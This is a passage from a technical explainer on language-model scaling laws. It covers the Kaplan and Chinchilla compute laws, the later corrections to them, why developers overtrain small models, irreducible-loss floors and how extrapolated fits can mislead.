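- B_crit grows as L^(−1/α_B), where α_B = 0.21 comes from the fit for the critical batch size.

Compute is 6 times the product of the three, and multiplying powers of L adds their exponents. Turning the result round to give L in terms of compute yields the exponent

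α_C = 1 / (1/α_S + 1/α_B + 1/α_N) = 1 / (1.3 + 4.8 + 13.0) ≈ 0.052

which is close to the 0.050 fitted directly to the edge. (The paper gives 0.052 in its appendix and 0.054 in its main text for the same expression.) All these exponents come from the same set of training runs, so the agreement shows that the fits are consistent with one another. It does not explain why any of them has the value it has.

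Model size contributes 13.0 of the total 19.1, so Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. They found by direct measurement that the best model size grows as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model about five times as large and trained it on about twice as many tokens. Later work revised this advice.

### How slowly the loss falls

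The compute law gives a loss of 2.66 nats for one petaflop/s-day and 1.76 nats for the 3,640 petaflop/s-days OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Perplexity falls from 14 to 6. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

Over such large ranges of compute, a small change in the exponent makes a large difference. Halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute at an exponent of 0.057, the raw curve's value, and about 1.9 million times at 0.048. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), warns that the choice of equation, training set-up and optimization method can each affect the fitted law and the conclusions researchers draw from it.

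Because the curve is shallow, a small error in measuring the loss also corresponds to a large difference in compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point. At a loss of 2.66 nats, a difference of 0.02 nats corresponds to about 16% of the compute. For the same reason, an improvement in training methods that lowers the loss only slightly may save a lot of compute.

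Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* questions whether these scaling laws show that language models scale well. It estimates that a year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given quality by a factor of three, but notes that each further step in quality still multiplies the compute needed by as much as before. Hestness and colleagues had seen much the same in 2017. However, a given percentage reduction in loss does not equal the same percentage gain in usefulness, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested that smooth improvement in loss might hide apparently sudden changes in ability.

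### The extension to GPT-3

Later in 2020 OpenAI tested the compute curve far beyond the range of the original runs. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3. They trained each on 300 billion tokens. For the graph of loss against compute, they added six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and again left embeddings out of the count.

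GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days are about 270 times the compute of a standard run of the largest earlier model. Over this additional distance, Brown and colleagues saw "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". The line fitted to the new models is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

as Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, also record in an equivalent form. At 3,640 petaflop/s-days it gives a loss of 1.73 nats.

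The earlier law had given 1.76 nats for this amount of compute. Strictly, that law should be applied to C_min rather than the compute actually used. The correction is modest because GPT-3's batches of 3.2 million tokens were well below the critical size, which is about 14 million tokens at this loss when calculated from the formula. C_min is then about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, and the prediction rises to 1.78 nats. Either way the error is no more than 3%. The raw curve, with its exponent of 0.057, would have been much further off, at 1.61 nats. Most of the improvement over the raw curve comes from the correction for batch size, which seems like a technicality on small models.

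The comparison is inexact. Only 22% of GPT-3's training text came from WebText2, while 60% came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a much larger collection of web pages. The held-out text also changed, and the context doubled to 2,048 tokens. Henighan and colleagues estimate that these differences change the loss by less than about 2%, but the gap between 1.73 and 1.76 is also about 2%, so the close match in the third digit may be luck. The exponent is better evidence because it hardly changed even though the training text did.

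The GPT-3 results don't show whether the line stays straight. Raising compute about 300-fold lowers the loss by only about a quarter, and a power law with a low floor looks much like one without a floor over such a small drop. Henighan and colleagues tried to estimate the floor for language from these models but could not get a meaningful value.

In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind researchers plotted loss against model size and fitted a power law to models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher, their 280-billion-parameter model, departed noticeably from the line on many test sets, though it stayed on the line for a collection of old books. The researchers suggested that they had trained Gopher too little for its size or that the trend stops being a power law at this scale. They did not plot loss against compute, so their result does not directly contradict the GPT-3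 curve, but it shows that a line fitted to small models can mispredict the loss of a large one.

### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues repeated the experiment on other kinds of data. They turned pictures and video into sequences of tokens and trained transformers to predict the next token, as in a language model. For mathematics, they used a program that generates school-style problems and measured the loss only on the answers.

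On these data the curves did level off, so the researchers could fit a floor:

L = E + (C₀/C)^α

where E is the irreducible loss and C₀ is a constant. The part above the floor follows a power law.

| Data | Fitted floor (nats per token) | Exponent | Cut in the loss above the floor from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% |
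| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% |

These exponents are two to four times the language exponent, but they describe only the loss above the floor, while the language exponent describes the whole loss. Subtracting a floor from the language curve would make it steeper too.

Loss gets close to its fitted floor with little compute on the smallest images. For a whole image of 8 × 8 pixels, the floor is 602 nats, and a model trained with one petaflop/s-day is only about 4 nats above it. Getting within 1 nat would take about 1,900 petaflop/s-days. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, the same formula gives 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop/s-days to get that close, which is far too much compute to be practical.

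For every kind of data, the best model size grew with compute roughly as C^0.7, much as it had for language. Henighan and colleagues had not expected this and could not explain it. The result seemed to confirm that the advice about large models applied generally. But the experiments shared most of their methods, including the fixed choices about training, so an error in those methods could have affected them all.

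### Where two of the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out in their own paper that the compute law must eventually fail, even if text had no irreducible loss. The problem is how little data the recommended training runs would use. If the model processes each token only once, the best run for a given amount of compute uses about

D = 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 tokens

so a thousand times the compute calls for only six times the data. The data law puts a limit on how low the loss can go with D tokens, however large the model and however many times it processes them. Since that limit falls as D^(−0.095), and D grows as C^0.26, the limit falls only as about C^(−0.025), which the paper rounds to C^(−0.03). The compute law falls about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines with different slopes, and they have to cross. Beyond the crossing,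 the compute law gives a loss lower than the data make possible.

Kaplan and colleagues placed the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because the two lines meet at a small angle. The rounded constants printed in the paper put the crossing nearer to 10^5 petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats per token.

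They also conjectured that, if a larger model could not improve without a quite different amount of data, a model at the crossing might already have extracted all the reliable information in text. The irreducible loss would then be roughly 1.7 nats. This conjecture was based on the crossing of two extrapolated lines, and the models had not come near that loss.

When the paper appeared, it described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. Within the same year, GPT-3 used more than a third of 10^4 petaflop/s-days, and its loss was still close to the line. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post that projected the abilities of larger models, estimated that OpenAI had used about six times the minimum compute that the data law implies for GPT-3's loss. By that estimate, GPT-3 had not yet reached the crossing.

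Henighan and colleagues found the same kind of crossing for small images. Large models need fewer passes over the data than small ones, and their training curves approach the limit set by the data law. This gain in efficiency may explain part of the compute curve's steepness, but it has to end once a model can learn all it can from the data in a single pass. The researchers suggested that the compute curve would then bend to follow the data limit, and extra compute would lower the loss more slowly. They did not train models large enough to test this.

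Developers have since trained models with well over 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute. The crossing came from the earlier advice to let data grow so slowly, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) replaced with the finding that model size and data should both grow as C^0.50. If data grow at that rate, the limit from the data law falls as about C^(−0.048), almost parallel to the compute curve, and the two lines no longer meet near the scale of real training runs.

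## Dividing compute between model size and data

For a given amount of compute C, the formula C = 6ND fixes only the product of model size N and training tokens D. A developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more, and the two will usually end with different losses. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on training, compares model size to the aperture of a telescope and training data to the exposure time of a photograph taken through it. A long exposure can partly make up for a narrow aperture, as more data can for a smaller model.

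A curve of loss against compute depends on how researchers split each compute budget between model size and data. If all their models are too large for the data they are trained on, every point is higher than it needs to be, and the curve understates how much compute can reduce loss. If the imbalance also grows with compute, the curve is too flat.

By 2021 developers were following Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation to spend most additional compute on larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind then trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens. Across these three models, the number of tokens per parameter fell from 1.7 to 0.5.

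### Three ways to find the best split

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, they included embedding parameters in both N and C.

Hoffmann and colleagues also matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Developers normally lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the loss improves as the rate gets small. A run that stops while the rate is still high therefore ends with a worse loss than a run planned for that length. They found that the loss was clearly worse when the planned length exceeded the actual length by more than 25%.

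They estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. At 1,500 levels of compute they noted which run had the lowest loss.
- **Equal-compute profiles.** They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes with each. Plotted against model size, the final losses for one budget form a valley, and a fitted parabola locates its lowest point.
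- **A fitted formula.** They fitted one equation for the loss, in terms of N and D, to the final results of all the runs, and calculated the best split from it.

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Tokens for 1 billion parameters | Tokens for 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 20 billion | 3.7 trillion |
| Equal-compute profiles | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 20 billion | 4.3 trillion |
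| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 27 billion | 12 trillion |

All three methods contradict the 2020 exponent of 0.73 for model size. The first two give a little over 20 tokens per parameter at every size in the table, and 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. The third gives roughly the same ratio for small models but about 70 at GPT-3's size. Researchers took two years to explain this discrepancy.

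The result does not seem to depend much on the kind of text. Equal-compute profiles gave an exponent for model size of 0.50 on web pages and 0.53 on computer code.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's training compute, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the three methods estimated an optimal model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, and its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, compared with Gopher's 7.75. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

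The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm and tokenizer slightly, and a model that processes four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on some of the test passages. A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. DeepMind used 10^21 FLOP each to train one model of the size its first method recommended (2.8 billion parameters) and one of the size recommended in 2020 (4.7 billion), with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. DeepMind had no direct tests at budgets between this one and Gopher's, which is almost 600 times as large.

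### The formula and its lowest point

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

To find the best split, suppose that N grows by 1% and D shrinks by 1%, so that compute stays the same. The second term falls by about α% and the third rises by about β%. At the best split these changes cancel, because otherwise a small shift in one direction would lower the loss. Therefore

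α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and size and data grow at the same rate. If α is larger, as in the published fit, extra parameters run into diminishing returns sooner, so data should grow faster.

Putting the best N back into A/N^α multiplies its exponent by −α, and putting the best D into B/D^β multiplies its exponent by −β. Both terms then fall as the same power of compute:

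L = E + K × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where K combines the other constants. With the published values the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154, so ten times the compute removes 30% of the loss above E. This looks much steeper than the exponent of 0.050 from 2020, but that one describes the whole loss. Near GPT-3's compute, only about 0.27 nats lie above E, so removing 30% of them lowers the whole loss by 4%. Under the 2020 law it would fall by 11%.

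### An error in the published constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI investigated why the formula disagreed with the other two methods. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they extracted the results of 245 runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They excluded five outliers with very little training data and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

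| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.154 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 | 0.178 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a run of 100 billion tokens. More seriously, DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants. The researchers had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the program's stopping rule was too loose for numbers that small. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

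The early stop had also produced a suspiciously narrow range for the model-size exponent in the 2022 paper, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their refit gives an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree. Some constants are still uncertain; the standard error of B, for example, is more than half its value. But errors in B and β largely offset each other within the range of the data, so the predicted losses are more reliable than the constants.

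In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues checked the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper. The counts do not match the paper's descriptions of the models, and they differ by up to 15.2% depending on how one calculates them. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count the researchers used, but it drifted with compute when they added the same number of parameters to every model. Including or leaving out embeddings has a similar effect.

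More recent formulas couple the size and data terms instead of adding them, so that whichever of the two is scarcer accounts for most of the loss. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the terms gave about three times as much error as coupling them on its own runs. In *Skaling* (2026), a coupled formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to larger models on one set of runs, though the two were nearly equal on the furthest extrapolations.

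### GPT-3's compute, split in different ways

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so

N = √(3.15 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

and D is about 1.02 trillion tokens. The table compares this split with the real one and two others, using both sets of constants. The first row follows the 2020 recommendation, which for this much compute means roughly 500 billion parameters.

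| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 105 billion | 0.2 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 20 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| 8 billion | 6.6 trillion | 820 | 1.97 | 2.03 |

These predictions apply to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so they are not comparable with the 1.73 nats that OpenAI measured for GPT-3. Only the differences within a column matter, and they are small. The 2024 constants imply that GPT-3 had more than three times the optimal number of parameters, and that this raised its loss by less than 0.02 nats. The coupled formula of Huang and colleagues gives a gap of about the same size, though this requires extrapolating far beyond the small models used to fit it.

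For a fixed amount of compute, predicted loss changes little near the best split between model size and data, because the decrease in one term almost cancels the increase in the other. Even so, under the 2024 constants, a model with the best split would have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 40% less compute.

The waste would have grown if developers had kept following the 2020 advice. Under that advice, data grows only as C^0.27, so the data term falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.366), or about C^(−0.10). Halving the term takes roughly 1,100 times the compute, instead of about 50 times with the best split.

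### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because Kaplan's group measured losses partway through training runs, when the learning rate was still high. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that other causes mattered more.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, identify embedding parameters as a reason the two laws differ. In DeepMind's models, embeddings make up half of all parameters when there are about 10 million other parameters, and a larger share in smaller models. This share shrinks as models grow, so the number of non-embedding parameters grows proportionally faster than the total.

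The distortion is easy to calculate for very small models, where nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total parameter count is roughly proportional to the cube root of the non-embedding count. Suppose the best total size and the best amount of data each grow as the square root of the true compute. The non-embedding count then grows as the power 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 of the true compute. Compute without embeddings is proportional to the non-embedding count times the data, so it grows as the power 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 of the true compute. The non-embedding count therefore grows as the power 1.5/2 = 0.75 of compute without embeddings, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported.

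Pearce and Song also simulated the 2020 study. They took the Chinchilla formula, left out the embeddings and generated training curves for 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The best model size grew as C^0.78 with the 2024 constants and as C^0.74 with the 2022 ones. Fitting the simulated losses without an irreducible term gave a loss exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, near the uncorrected 0.057 from 2020. Much of the conflict thus comes from measuring a curved relationship at small model sizes.

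Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They corrected features of the 2020 set-up one after another.

| Set-up | Exponent for N, first collection | Exponent for N, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.84 | 0.86 |
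| Counting the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decrease to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then corrected it for batch size.

The 2020 study did not count the arithmetic of the output layer, the model's last step, in C, an omission that matters most in small models. Its warm-up, the opening stretch of a run during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. That was longer than the best run for some of the small models. These models needed extra tokens to get through it, so the best size at low compute appeared smaller than it was and the line came out too steep. Finally, a fixed batch of about half a million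 tokens left the smallest runs with only a few hundred updates.

DeepMind suggested matching the learning-rate decrease to each run, but this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without decreasing the learning rate. Decreasing the learning rate does lower the loss, but by similar amounts for competing model sizes. Some accounts still give the older explanation, including *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes the 2020 result to measurements from early in training.

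Porian and colleagues provide the stronger evidence, because their experiments used roughly as much compute as the original study, while Pearce and Song trained only models with fewer than 5 million parameters. Both groups identified the uncounted arithmetic as an error, but only Porian and colleagues identified the warm-up problem. When they kept the tuned settings and reintroduced the other two errors, they got an exponent of 0.72, almost exactly the published figure.

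All of these errors are largest in the smallest models and shrink as models grow, so they tilted the lower end of the line, which developers then extended to models a hundred times larger. The 2020 loss curve was less affected. Porian and colleagues found that the long warm-up and large batches made small models' losses too high, while the uncounted arithmetic made their compute too low, and the two effects nearly cancelled. This may be a coincidence, but it helps explain how the same study could predict GPT-3's loss well and still recommend the wrong model size.

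The exponent of 0.50 is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest compute budgets, so even smaller models might be best for very large runs. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian-first models, also estimates an exponent below 0.50, but from only five models.

### Why developers train small models for longer

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget. It does not include the compute needed to use the model, which is about 2N operations for each input or output token, where N is the number of parameters.

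A model with 30 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss, which is 1.97 nats by the 2024 constants, if it were trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 50% more compute than training Chinchilla, but each token it processed in use would take 60 billion operations instead of 140 billion. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 3.9 trillion tokens, which ten million people each using 10,000 tokens a day would reach in 39 days. By the same formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of training data.

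Many systems now generate several answers to one question, which further favours small models. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the operations that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, optimized model size, training data and the number of attempts together. On eight simple tasks, the best models were much smaller than the Chinchilla rule suggests and were trained on far more tokens per parameter. The researchers trained models in that range and confirmed the advantage, though all had fewer than a billion parameters. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct, but a system in use needs some way to recognize the correct answer.

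Developers now use far more tokens per parameter than the rule of thumb. Huang and colleagues collected the published figures for 257 base models. For dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those with fewer than a billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. For mixtures of experts, the median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 7B, a model released in 2025, on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026). That is about 860 tokens per parameter, or 43 times the rule-of-thumb ratio.

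### What this does to comparisons by compute

Training Olmo 3 7B took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 80% of GPT-3's compute, for a model one twenty-fifth the size. By the 2024 constants, its split between model size and data gives a loss about 0.04 nats higher than the best split would. A compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with 30% of the compute. Olmo's actual loss also reflects newer data and methods, which the formula doesn't cover. On a chart of loss against compute, the split puts a model like this above the compute-optimal curve and makes its training methods look less than a third as efficient as they are.

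The formula should still be usable this far from the best split. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which scaling laws still predicted the loss of models trained well past the compute-optimal amount of data.

A loss curve fitted to a series of models can have the wrong slope as well as the wrong height. If every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, even 860, size and data both grow as the square root of compute. The curve is then too high, but its slope hardly changes. However, developers often train a whole family of models on the same text. In *Neurograf v1*, the smallest of the five models has 160 million parameters and got 791 tokens per parameter, while the largest has 6 billion and got 22, so each was trained on about 130 billion tokens. The smallest model lies far above the compute-optimal curve and the largest almost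 on it. With the 2024 constants, a line fitted to the amounts by which their predicted losses exceed E would have an exponent of 0.23 instead of 0.18, and extending it would overestimate how much the next increase in compute reduces the loss.

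## The floor under the curve, and how far a fit can be extended

Researchers predict the loss of a larger model by extending a fitted curve beyond the largest run they have measured. The prediction depends on the shape they assume for the curve, and above all on how much of the loss they treat as irreducible.

### Why there has to be a floor

No model can remove the irreducible loss, E, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose a text reports a series of fair coin tosses. The best possible model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per toss. A model that always gives "heads" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.92 nats. Training can remove the difference, but it cannot bring the average loss below 0.69 nats.

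The same split applies to any text:

L = H + KL

H is the entropy of the text, which is the average loss of a model that predicts the true probability of every next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, so L cannot fall below H.

If text has any entropy, a power law without a floor eventually predicts a loss below it, which no model can achieve. The line that OpenAI fitted to the GPT-3 models, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), reaches 1 nat at about 3.5 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days (3 × 10^28 FLOP) and continues towards zero, so actual losses must depart from it at some point.

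Nobody knows H for ordinary language. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it, and estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The model Phi-3 scores about 0.6 bits per byte on Wikipedia articles, though it may have been trained on some of them, and Shannon's alphabet had no punctuation. Human guessing therefore doesn't help much to locate the floor. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reanalyzed Shannon's data in 1990 and found that the new information per character seemed to keep falling, roughly as a power law, as the reader got more context. If that is right, the floor is lower for a model that uses 100,000 tokens of context than for one that uses 1,000.

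A fitted E also differs somewhat from H because it includes the effects of whatever all the runs in the fit had in common, such as their context length and any weakness in the training method that more compute would not fix.

The idea of a floor is older than language models. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), a review by a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, begins with theoretical work from 1992. Amari and colleagues derived four kinds of learning curve, all power laws with exponents between −0.5 and −2, and allowed for a residual error that more data could not remove. According to *刚刚，翁荔博客上新* (机器之心, 2026), a partial Chinese translation of Weng's review, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) then combined a model-size term, a data term and a floor that depends on neither. DeepMind used the same form for Chinchilla two years later.

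### Two curves that agree and then part

It is hard to tell from a limited range of runs whether a curve has a floor. The first curve in the table below is close to the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020. The second is an invented curve with a floor of 1 nat.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | No floor: 2.66 × C^(−0.05) | With a floor: 1 + 1.67 × C^(−0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.67 |
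| 10 | 2.37 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| 10^6 | 1.33 | 1.48 |
| 10^8 | 1.06 | 1.32 |

Between 1 and 1,000 petaflop/s-days, the curves are never more than 0.015 nats apart. That is less than the roughly 0.02 nats of random variation between runs, so runs in this range could not reliably show which curve is correct. At 10^6 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the gap is 0.15 nats. A developer who relied on the first curve when the second was correct would need 60 times the planned compute to reach the expected loss.

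On logarithmic axes, the second curve has a slope of −α(L − E)/L, so it flattens as L approaches E. In this example, the slope goes from −0.056 at 1 petaflop/s-day to −0.043 at 1,000 and −0.029 at 10^6. A straight line with a slope of −0.05 fits the first part of the curve almost perfectly.

To estimate the floor, E, researchers in effect subtract different values from the measured losses and see which one leaves the straightest line on logarithmic axes. If the runs are all far above the floor, many values leave a nearly straight line. Henighan and colleagues had this problem with language in 2020. Even with DeepMind's larger set of runs, the estimate moved from 1.69 to 1.82 nats when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula.

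### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI made the best-known test of such a fit, and described it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. The runs in the fit used the same training method as GPT-4 but at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used no partial results from that run. The final loss landed close to the curve. (The report also extrapolated from smaller models to GPT-4's score on some coding problems.)

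Extending a fitted curve to 10,000 times the compute is a severe test of it. If the two curves in the table had been fitted to runs of up to 1,000 petaflop/s-days, they would predict losses of 1.19 and 1.39 nats at 10,000 times that compute, a difference of 17%. GPT-3 had extended the 2020 curve only about 300-fold. The GPT-4 result is therefore better evidence that a power law with a floor describes the curve, at least for one training method and one kind of text.

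OpenAI did not publish the constants, GPT-4's compute or the size of the error. The report calls the prediction highly accurate and supports this with a chart whose vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word, on which an error of 2% or 3% would be hard to see. The result also comes from a single run, which OpenAI reported after the prediction had come out well.

*Predictable Scale: Part II, Farseer* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for the loss in which the effect of additional data depends on the size of the model. The researchers trained about 1,000 language models for the project. When they extrapolated, the formula's average error in the loss was about 0.5%, compared with about 2.7% for the Chinchilla formula.

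### From errors in loss to errors in compute

Errors in loss look larger when converted into compute. Under a power law without a floor, L is proportional to C^(−α), so a change in loss by some factor corresponds to a change in compute by that factor raised to the power 1/α. If α is 0.05, 1/α is 20. Since 1.01^20 is 1.22, a 1% error in loss corresponds to a 22% error in compute. Similarly, a 0.5% error in loss corresponds to about 10% in compute, and a 2.7% error to about 70%.

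When the fit includes a floor, E, a given reduction in loss takes more compute, because added compute reduces only the part of the loss above E. The last column of this table starts from Chinchilla's predicted loss of about 1.97 nats under the 2024 constants, of which 0.16 nats lie above the floor.

| Reduction in loss | Compute multiplied by (no floor, exponent 0.05) | Compute multiplied by (from Chinchilla, floor of 1.82 nats) |
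|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 3% | 1.8 | 15 |

A curve can therefore predict loss very well and still give a poor estimate of compute. A 2% error in loss is acceptable to a developer who wants to know roughly what loss a planned run will reach, but it is a serious problem for anyone using the curve to work out how much compute a better training method has saved. That error could correspond to a factor of 1.5 or 5 in compute, depending on where the floor is.

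### What spoils a fit

Rounding alone can distort a fit. Near Chinchilla's loss, recording losses to two decimal places can introduce an error of 0.005 nats, equivalent to a difference of about 20% in compute. Weng's review includes an interactive simulation of such effects. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), readers can change the precision of the recorded losses, the amount of noise and the range of the fit, and see how small changes lead to quite different predictions.

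Measurement errors distort the fitted exponent less when the runs span a wider range of compute. Suppose two runs lie on a curve with an exponent of 0.05, one using 1 petaflop/s-day and the other 10, and their measured losses are each off by 0.02 nats in opposite directions. The fitted exponent could then be as low as 0.043 or as high as 0.057. If the second run used 1,000 petaflop/s-days instead, the exponent would lie between 0.047 and 0.053. If both fits were extended by another factor of 10,000 in compute, the error in the exponent alone would put the predicted loss off by about 7% for the narrower range and about 2.5% for the wider one.

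Poorly chosen training settings cause larger errors. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. For each size they tried random combinations of hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before a run, such as the learning rate). With 4 combinations per size they saw no scaling law, and with 16 the points were still too noisy to fit. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law.

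Small models were harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, four random tries have a 28% chance of including a combination that good for the smaller size and a 73% chance for the larger. Poor tuning therefore raises the measured loss most for small models, so the fitted line predicts too low a loss for large ones.

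This may explain much of the bad reputation of small-scale scaling laws. Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers and found that fits based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable, and that papers often left out details needed to reproduce their fits. Lourie and colleagues argue that much smaller models do show the regularity, and that researchers had rarely searched hard enough to find it. The search takes relatively little compute, since a single run with a billion parameters uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

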